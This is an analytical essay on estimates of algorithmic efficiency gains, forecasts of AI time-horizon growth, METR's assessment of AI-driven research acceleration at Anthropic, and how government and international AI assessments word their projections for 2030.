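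Some calculations treat algorithmic efficiency as a separate input. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5-fold better hardware, 2.5-fold more investment and 3-fold better algorithms to get roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute. But if part of the threefold algorithmic gain exists only because training runs are getting larger, that gain would shrink whenever growth in hardware and investment slowed.

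The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen. In a simpler check, Ho and colleagues tracked how much compute later models needed to match particular older ones, including two language models from 2019. The compute needed fell 1.7-fold a year for matching Megatron-LM and 4.1-fold a year for matching GPT-2. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a much larger difference in image recognition, where the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months and the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks.

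### Index-based and newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses its capability index to estimate efficiency, with this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The researchers estimated k, the value of extra compute, from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation shared the same methods and data but differed in size. The researchers then measured how fast b, the quality of the methods, rose among the most capable models. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

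Estimating k from the first Llama generation alone gives a 5-fold gain a year, compared with 4-fold from the second and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. Other methods applied to the same collection of scores give central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold. The researchers assume that gains don't depend on scale, and say they lack the data to test this.

Some of the highest estimates measure "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reports a weighted average of 60× per year over several levels of capability. The median is 16×, and the author expects about 20× overall for the next year.

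Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can raise estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even though DistilBERT could not have been made without that model.

The lowest recent estimate, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, comes from an experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each combination of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest.

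Their starting point, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the estimate excludes the gain from switching to Transformers, the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. A 12-fold gain from data would more than close the 6.5-fold gap that the reconstruction leaves. But Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

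| Method | What it covers | Central estimate per year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale training experiments | Designs and text, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Reconstruction from experiments | Designs, relative to an LSTM, up to 2023 | 2.1× | No annual range |
| Scaling law with a time term | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Capability index | Mostly initial training | 6× | 1–50× |
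| Catch-up trends | Repeating existing capabilities | 20× | 2–200× |
| Overall judgement by an Epoch AI researcher | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The narrow range in the first row reflects noise in one set of small experiments, not confidence about progress in general.

Post-training is the least well-measured part, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that early reasoning models improved about as much on science and maths benchmarks as they would have with ten times the initial training compute. That was a single improvement, so it doesn't establish an annual rate. Anthropic estimates a threefold annual gain from post-training, but describes the estimate as informal and gives no reasoning for it.

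The tenfold figure in the last row is therefore a judgement by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study and finds the figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough for that, although better data could account for part of the gain. Ho also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which had equal training compute. The newer model's much higher score on a knowledge test implies progress of only two- to fivefold a year.

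Several estimates cluster around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three with halving times between six and eight months, but they measure different things. One is Ho and colleagues' estimate for training. Another is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third is based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts that rate at 3.22-fold a year for graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Cheaper answers don't necessarily mean cheaper training, so this only weakly confirms the training estimate.

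### What the methods agree on

By all the central estimates, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by at least a third each year. Even the lowest estimate, a 1.57-fold efficiency gain per year, is faster than the long-run improvement in hardware performance per dollar.

The studies that compare extra compute with better methods also agree that compute did more to advance the best models. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the gains they studied to scaling. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of leading models to compute. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold at the top of their sample, while shared methods improved 7.5-fold.

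Progress has also been uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with about a fifth of all gains over nine years, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72% of the gains they could reconstruct. It is the largest single advance in both analyses.

Researchers do not agree on a rate of efficiency improvement that applies to every model. "Threefold a year" is a reasonable summary for one large set of language models up to 2023, provided that anyone citing it also states that the estimate has a wide uncertainty interval, combines gains from algorithms and data, and assumes that small and large training runs benefit equally.

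## Whether efficiency gains will continue

Anyone who projects threefold annual efficiency gains into the 2030s assumes that whatever produced past gains will keep growing. Developers improve their training methods by developing ideas, writing code and running experiments, so the gains could depend on people, on chips or on AI systems that do part of the work. Because all of these inputs have grown together, the past record fits several explanations, which imply different forecasts if spending limits slow the growth of compute.

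### What produces better methods

Researchers may have more ideas than they can test. If so, compute for experiments limits how quickly methods improve, and methods will improve more slowly if that compute grows more slowly.

If good researchers are in short supply, slower growth in compute would hold back training runs but not the discovery of new methods, as long as companies kept hiring. AI systems could ease that shortage, because each better model can do more of the research that leads to its successor. Methods might then improve faster even while compute grew more slowly. In the extreme case, called a software-only singularity, progress would keep accelerating without extra chips.

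The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a few inventions saved more compute in larger training runs. If so, most of the measured efficiency gain would stop growing when training runs stopped growing, no matter who did the research. The gain would also have helped the largest developers more than small ones.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues work out what follows if experiments set the pace. They start by treating the time horizon as a function F of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

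horizon = F(A × C)

It follows that:

growth of horizon = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates are logarithmic, so fourfold annual growth is a rate of ln 4, or 1.39.

They then need an equation for how algorithms improve. They borrow one that economists use for the production of ideas, with experimental compute E as the only input:

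rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The value λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows what β does:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

As algorithms get better, each further percentage of improvement takes more experiments. If E stopped growing, A would improve ever more slowly. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

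growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Compute has been growing so quickly that half of any gap from this rate closes within months. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate. Combining the equations gives:

growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that s stayed constant. As long as s stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

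The paper estimates s at about 0.454 and takes λ ÷ β, about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, very close to METR's seven. If compute grows twofold a year, the doubling time is 13.6 months.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If s is constant, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

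The regression used a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, but a single slope for all 30 data points. That slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest with relatively little text for its size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. With s at 0.454, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

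This is reasonable evidence for the step from effective compute to horizon, over about four orders of magnitude. But methods hardly change within a family, so it provides no evidence for the ideas equation, which is where the rival explanations disagree.

The slope may also be falling. A slightly bent curve fits the data a little better, at 97%. With that curve, a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

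### The forecast under OpenAI's plan

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute after 2030 would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

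This slowdown delays the one-month horizon by four years at 50% success, to 2033, and by seven years at 80% success. The 80% delay is longer because models reach that milestone later, so more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. For example, if horizon growth fell to a third of its previous rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due two years later would be delayed by four years, and one due four years later would be delayed by eight.

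Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the 2033 date looks much too late. By November 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours, about two doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). Even at seven months per doubling, they would reach a month in early 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan had much effect.

The proportional rule could still be right, but the recent speedup in growth would then need an explanation. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 196 days since 2019. If compute grew fourfold a year on the slower trend, then under the rule it must have grown about eightfold a year on the faster one. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's total compute grew much more slowly than that in 2024 and 2025. Its research compute may have grown faster than the total, and reasoning models may have provided a one-time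 boost. If neither explains the speedup, something besides compute was driving progress.

### If research labour matters

An appendix to the paper drops the assumption that research labour does not limit algorithmic progress. It makes progress depend on both experiments and labour L:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

In this equation, α is the weight of labour, and more of one input can partly make up for less of the other. Whitfill and colleagues use an α of 0.67 for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. They find that if staff keeps growing at that rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff numbers grow too slowly to make up for much of the lost compute.

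AI labour could grow much faster. The table puts other growth rates into the appendix's equation, scaled so that the first row matches METR's original seven months:

| Annual growth in compute | Annual growth in research labour | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 7 months |
| 2× | 1.6× | 12 months |
| 2× | 3× | 9 months |
| 2× | 6.7× | 7 months |
| None | 1.6× | About 4 years |
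| None | 10× | 10 months |

Research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold every year to offset a halving of compute growth. A single large increase would speed up progress only until the remaining improvements became correspondingly harder to find.

The lower rows also hold only if labour can replace experiments. If researchers must run a large test to find out whether an idea works, adding more researchers will achieve little. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a compute slowdown would limit how many a company could run, although each one could still become more capable.

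### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers internal data that no outside evaluator had seen before. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR, which does not accept payment for such work.

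METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Statement | METR's estimate | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the index, relative to the earlier period | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) | Observed trend |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× | Observed trend |
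| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4× | Observed trend |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2×, plausibly 1.3–3× | Judgement |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Judgement about causes |

Epoch AI had found that its index sped up in April 2024. Almost all of METR's comparison period came after then, so the baseline was already fast.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

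Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could reflect a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of what is sustaining it now. An 80% share of a 90% increase is a 72% increase, or about 1.7-fold, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the speed-up from AI alone. This surprised them because, less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

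They then used the new figure to update their forecast for automated AI research. Their full model gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The two dates are more than a year apart, even though both methods start from evidence about the same company.

### How much help a doubled pace requires

AI has to speed up research labour by much more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

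Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying research labour by about ten.

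The result is sensitive to the weight given to labour. With Whitfill and colleagues' weight of 0.67 instead of one half, a 3- to 5-fold increase in labour would be enough, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If labour could not replace experiments at all, even a hundredfold increase would not double the pace, and the acceleration that METR measured would need another cause.

Anthropic's staff have informally put the effect of AI on their work at about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weak support for it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately.

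Code output is easier to count than research progress, but it isn't the same thing. Kwa analysed Anthropic's figures by asking how much of researchers' work is not coding. If that other work takes half their time and has to keep pace with the code, even instantaneous coding could only double their useful output. A much larger increase in code would mean that they were doing work they had previously thought not worth the effort, or that code was replacing other kinds of work.

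### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. In November 2026, Anthropic stated publicly whether it was relying on observations or on a forecast.

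On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the announcement is based on where Anthropic expects its research to go.

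It is reasonable to let a forecast trigger a safety policy, because benchmarks show acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But the announcement is not a measurement of doubled progress. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

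The observed evidence put Anthropic close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted what METR describes as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover the questions on which the rival explanations disagree. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis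 of possible bottlenecks.

When people disputed METR's time horizons, they could download the data, refit the curves and show how much each choice mattered. They cannot do that with the claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled. Two people who both accept it may only be trusting the same evaluators, and neither can check whether a different analysis would change the result.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

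The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. Without the redacted figures, a reader could have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

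METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. An assessment can still cite METR's twofold figure as the judgement of evaluators with special access. Only the public benchmark scores count as shared data, and they do not show what caused the acceleration.

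### Observations that would separate the explanations

A slowdown in compute at a company that relies heavily on AI research would be the clearest test. If its rate of progress fell in proportion, that would support Whitfill and colleagues' assumption. If progress slowed much less, labour would matter more than they assumed. To tell which had happened, outsiders would need figures for the company's research compute, not just its total compute.

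Several other observations could help sooner:

- **Progress at a fixed training budget.** Researchers could train small models with each year's newest methods and the same amount of compute. If past gains came mainly from larger training runs, efficiency at that budget would improve slowly. If AI systems are finding generally useful methods, it should improve faster than before.
- **Differences between developers.** Two companies with similar growth in research compute may use AI to very different extents. If AI labour is driving the acceleration, the heavier user should be progressing faster.
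- **The pace after a jump.** If an unusually large training run caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, progress should return to its earlier rate once compute is back on trend. Growing AI labour could sustain the faster pace or increase it.
- **Controlled trials.** A developer could give similar research teams equal compute and restrict some of them to older AI systems. Comparing the methods they discovered would measure AI's contribution more directly than surveys or counts of code.

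Independent researchers can already run the fixed-budget test on openly published methods, but that would leave out methods developers keep secret. The other tests require internal records of compute, staff and AI use. METR saw such records at Anthropic but could publish only part of them.

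## How current assessments word their projections

Most officials read about AI projections in assessments written for governments, such as the International AI Safety Report, rather than in the underlying studies. Bengio and colleagues published the report's second edition in February 2026, and it appears to be the latest. Its section on capabilities by 2030 has a box of key information, followed by a longer main text and a technical supplement. The box gives most of the main text's projections but fewer of their conditions.

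### Observations, projections and judgements

The section's main statements about compute, efficiency and task length fall into different categories:

| Statement | Where it appears | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute has grown about fivefold a year | Main text | Observation |
| If that continues until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times today's compute | Main text | Projection with its condition |
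| Training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data | Key information | Judgement about feasibility |
| Algorithmic efficiency has improved 2 to 6 times a year | Main text | Observation, from one study |
| Experts project that training methods will become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year | Key information | Projection without a condition |
| The length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time has doubled every seven months | Main text | Observation |
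| At the current rate of improvement, AI will complete software tasks of several days by 2030 | Key information | Projection with its condition |
| Current growth in inputs is technically feasible until around 2030 | Main text | Judgement about feasibility |

The main text usually gives a measurement first and then introduces the projection with "if". It also warns that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks lack the messiness of real software work. The box keeps the "if" for task length but omits the success rate.

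The main text also reports some forecasts by named groups, which are easy to check because they include probabilities. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the best score on the benchmark's three easier tiers at 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast was clearly too low.

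A METR survey separates a forecast from one of its conditions. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. The generalists' figure apparently rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Because the 18% is conditional on that assumption, someone who doubts the assumption can still accept the figure.

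### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The box and the main text give very different figures for growth in training compute by 2030. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 in three years (5³) and by 3,125 in five (5⁵). The larger figure fits the period from 2025 to 2030. The smaller one may cover only three years of growth, or it may reflect a slowdown to an average of 2.6-fold a year over five years.

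The Report does not say which explanation is right. The main text cites two Epoch AI publications for the annual growth rate behind the 3,000-fold figure. The box has no citations, and its figure of 125 appears nowhere else in the section. The 125 could be a mistake or a deliberately cautious forecast.

If the writers counted only three years, the box agrees with the main text about the growth rate, but if they expected a slowdown, it contradicts the main text's premise that the trend continues. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, which ties growth in time horizons to growth in compute, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.6-fold would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to nearly 12 months.

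### "10-100x less compute by 2030"

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for the same result falls roughly threefold a year, with an uncertainty range of twofold to sixfold. Near the end of the main text, Bengio and colleagues describe the range as the uncertainty in that estimate, but elsewhere they call it a projection and a yearly "performance gain". A sixfold change here means that the same result takes a sixth of the compute, not that performance is six times better.

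The main text then applies the range to 2030. It states that if progress continues "at the upper bound of current estimates", models could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute. The upper bound is sixfold a year, which gives a much larger saving:

| Annual efficiency gain | Saving after four years | Saving after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16× | 32× |
| 3× | 81× | 243× |
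| 6× | 1,296× | 7,776× |

A 10- to 100-fold saving over four years corresponds to annual gains of about two- to threefold, the lower half of the range. At sixfold a year, the saving would pass 100-fold in about two years and seven months.

The mistake matters to regulators, whom the passage addresses. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. After a 100-fold saving, developers could match a model at that threshold with 10²³ FLOP. After a 1,296-fold saving, they would need less than 10²² FLOP, which many more organisations could afford.

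### Which rate is "current"

The box's task-length projection assumes that capabilities improve "at their current rate", meaning METR's average since 2019. Starting from half an hour in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 95 hours, or 12 eight-hour days, at the beginning of 2030. "Multiple days" is therefore a fair description.

METR estimates that 50% horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon instead doubled at that rate, it would reach about 2,500 hours by the beginning of 2030, or more than a year of full-time work. METR published this estimate in early 2026, probably too late for the Report to use. But "current rate" doesn't specify which years the rate is based on, and that choice changes the projected horizon from days to more than a year of work. Stating the doubling time and the period it covers would remove the ambiguity.

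### Where the Report mentions investment

In the technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues write that chip supply is unlikely to stop the trend before 2030 "if investment is sustained". They add that nobody knows whether it will be sustained, and that this is a major reason why future capabilities are uncertain.

This uncertainty is much less visible earlier in the section. The box begins by stating that investment is expected to grow significantly, without naming who expects it. It then lists technical limits and energy as factors that could hold back progress "despite large investments". It mentions difficulty raising capital only for the period after 2030. The executive summary likewise gives data and energy as examples of what might slow progress.

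The main text explains, in a passage on diminishing returns, that companies may cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints, and that growth in training compute would then slow substantially. But this passage comes after the text has called the trend technically feasible. Someone who reads only the box could conclude that funding is secure and that the doubt is about physics and engineering.

### What the multiples are multiples of

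Other assessments give compute multiples for 2030 relative to different baseline models. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of "today's largest models", meaning those of 2025. The Report's supplement and the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) both give 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

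To compare these figures, the table below converts each one to compute. It assumes that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that "today's" largest model is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Source | Multiple by 2030 | Starting point | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, key information | 125 | Not stated | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| International AI Safety Report, supplement | 10,000 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
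| OECD paper | 10,000 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 1,000 | Largest models of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| International AI Safety Report, main text | 3,000 | "Today" | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |

The largest multiple corresponds to one of the smaller training runs, because Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The Report's three figures imply training runs that differ in compute by a factor of about 25.

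Even "today's largest models" is ambiguous. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is about 10²⁹ FLOP, so its 1,000-fold figure implies a starting point of about 10²⁶, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A thousandfold increase over five years means compute grows about fourfold a year, and the 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4 implies roughly the same rate or slightly less.

Whether compute grows fourfold or fivefold a year affects the Report's claim that current growth is feasible until around 2030. That claim relies on Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run would reach that size in late 2029 at fourfold growth and in the first half of 2029 at fivefold. The 3,000-fold figure implies a run more than seven times larger than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would be feasible only near the top of Epoch AI's ranges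 for power and chips.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues put recent trends and uncertainties under separate headings. A short section describes what AI systems could do by October 2025. Two longer sections cover uncertainties about progress and about its inputs, and the scenarios follow. The sections on uncertainty also contain past growth rates, usually next to the reasons they might not last.

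The passage on compute states that training runs could reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, then immediately adds that this would require high levels of investment, which depend on continued economic returns. The paper also notes that algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. The Report's main text leaves out this possibility and suggests that algorithmic progress would account for more of the gains if spending on compute fell.

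The paper's four scenarios also appear in the International AI Safety Report, where a paragraph headed "Pathway" explains how each could come about:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumptions named in the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Diminishing returns, limited access to compute, a large drop in investment *or* no major breakthroughs |
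| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Weaknesses such as poor learning on the job persist, returns to investors fall, and supplies run short |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Compute and data keep growing, and new methods overcome current weaknesses |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | Growth continues or speeds up, with major breakthroughs and more help from AI in building AI |

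Every scenario names its assumptions, but none isolates a single one. The first lists four possible causes of a stall, any of which might be enough. If progress did stall, the scenario would not help readers find out why, although a shortage of money and a technical limit would call for different policies. The two slower scenarios list falling investment as a cause, but the pathways of the two faster ones do not mention that investors would have to keep paying.

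The "Progress continues" scenario also assumes that AI will do as well on many kinds of professional work as on the software and research tasks METR measured. That assumption is separate from the trend in METR's data, which is consistent with the task length in the scenario. At a seven-month doubling time, the 80% time horizon would reach a month of work around the middle of 2030.

"Progress stalls" describes a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025. By November 2026, the best systems could complete tasks about a working week long in half of their attempts, so a plateau beginning now would leave AI well above the late-2025 level.

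The OECD gives no probabilities for its four scenarios because it considers the future too uncertain. That avoids false precision, but it makes the scenarios look equally likely. The experts it consulted agreed only that the evidence could not rule any of them out.

### The UK's AI Scenarios 2030

The UK Government Office for Science took a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which builds five scenarios from six "critical uncertainties": capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The scenarios follow three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Scenarios with the same trajectory can still differ in how widely people use AI or how many jobs it replaces, so readers can separate a dispute about capability from one about its effects.

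The new edition strengthens this separation by splitting job losses from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. But it weakens the separation by moving constraints on compute, data and algorithms into the "capability" uncertainty, which puts progress and its causes on the same scale. The overview then defines each trajectory by its result, such as AI that "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks", without naming the inputs that would produce it.

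The Government Office for Science describes its scenarios as tools for testing policies, not predictions, and leaves their likelihood out of scope. Yet its first key finding, that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", is a forecast. Another sentence reports METR's measurements of task length, four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, then adds that there are early signs of a rise to tasks lasting weeks. The measurements are observations and the rise to weeks is a projection, but both share one set of citations. The Office does warn immediately afterwards that the benchmark covers specific tasks at partial reliability.

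### The UN panel's first reports

The July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats task length in much the same way as the International AI Safety Report. It cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months, then projects that agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and is one of the panel's two co-chairs.

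The range of four to seven months seems to reflect a change in the rate over time, because a chart later in the report shows doubling times of 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. Over four years, doubling every four months gives about 35 times as much growth as doubling every seven.

Another chart mixes planned spending with actual spending. Its caption says that capital spending by the largest cloud companies "has risen about five times since 2023", from about $150 billion to a projected $770 billion in 2026. Observed spending in the first quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about $650 billion, a little over four times the 2023 figure.

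The preliminary report is least carefully worded on the long term. It lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" as part of a possible trajectory, but gives no date and no account of what would have to happen first. The chapter on economics is more carefully worded, presenting a tenfold rise in output as the result of one scenario of full automation, alongside much lower estimates.

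The panel's first thematic brief, from its later work, is a clearer example. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what a security incident at OpenAI showed from what more capable agents might do. A second brief, described in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), covers how countries can build AI capacity and is not mainly about projections. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the website for its *Preliminary Report*.

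### What the writers have to balance

Readers may spend only a few minutes on these assessments, so a summary cannot repeat every interval and footnote. Officials also often need one number to plan with. Scenarios without probabilities can be useful too. For example, a department checking whether a policy would still work if progress were very fast needs to know that such progress is plausible, even if nobody can say how likely it is.

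The writers also have to agree on a text. The International AI Safety Report's writing group includes Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, and Tom Davidson, whose economic model now gives much earlier dates for human-level AI than it first did. Both can accept that progress might stall or accelerate by 2030, but they would probably not agree on a single forecast. Words such as "could" and "plausible" make a joint text possible. The UN panel's members affirm only broad agreement with its report and don't have to endorse every point.

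Governments add to the pressure on assessments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to remain credible. A statement that compute will grow only if investors keep funding it should cause little difficulty for either group, because it leaves open whether they will.

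The need for consensus and brevity explains much of the cautious wording, but neither requires leaving out conditions. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* states its main condition in a single clause in the introduction: "As long as investment keeps growing".

### One sentence rewritten

The International AI Safety Report's sentence about 125-fold growth takes 27 words. A version that separates the observation from the condition could read:

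> The computing power used to train the largest AI models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2025. If developers keep raising their spending enough to sustain that rate, the largest training run of 2030 will use about 3,000 times as much computing power as the largest of 2025. Power and chips may run short before then, and nobody knows whether investment will continue.

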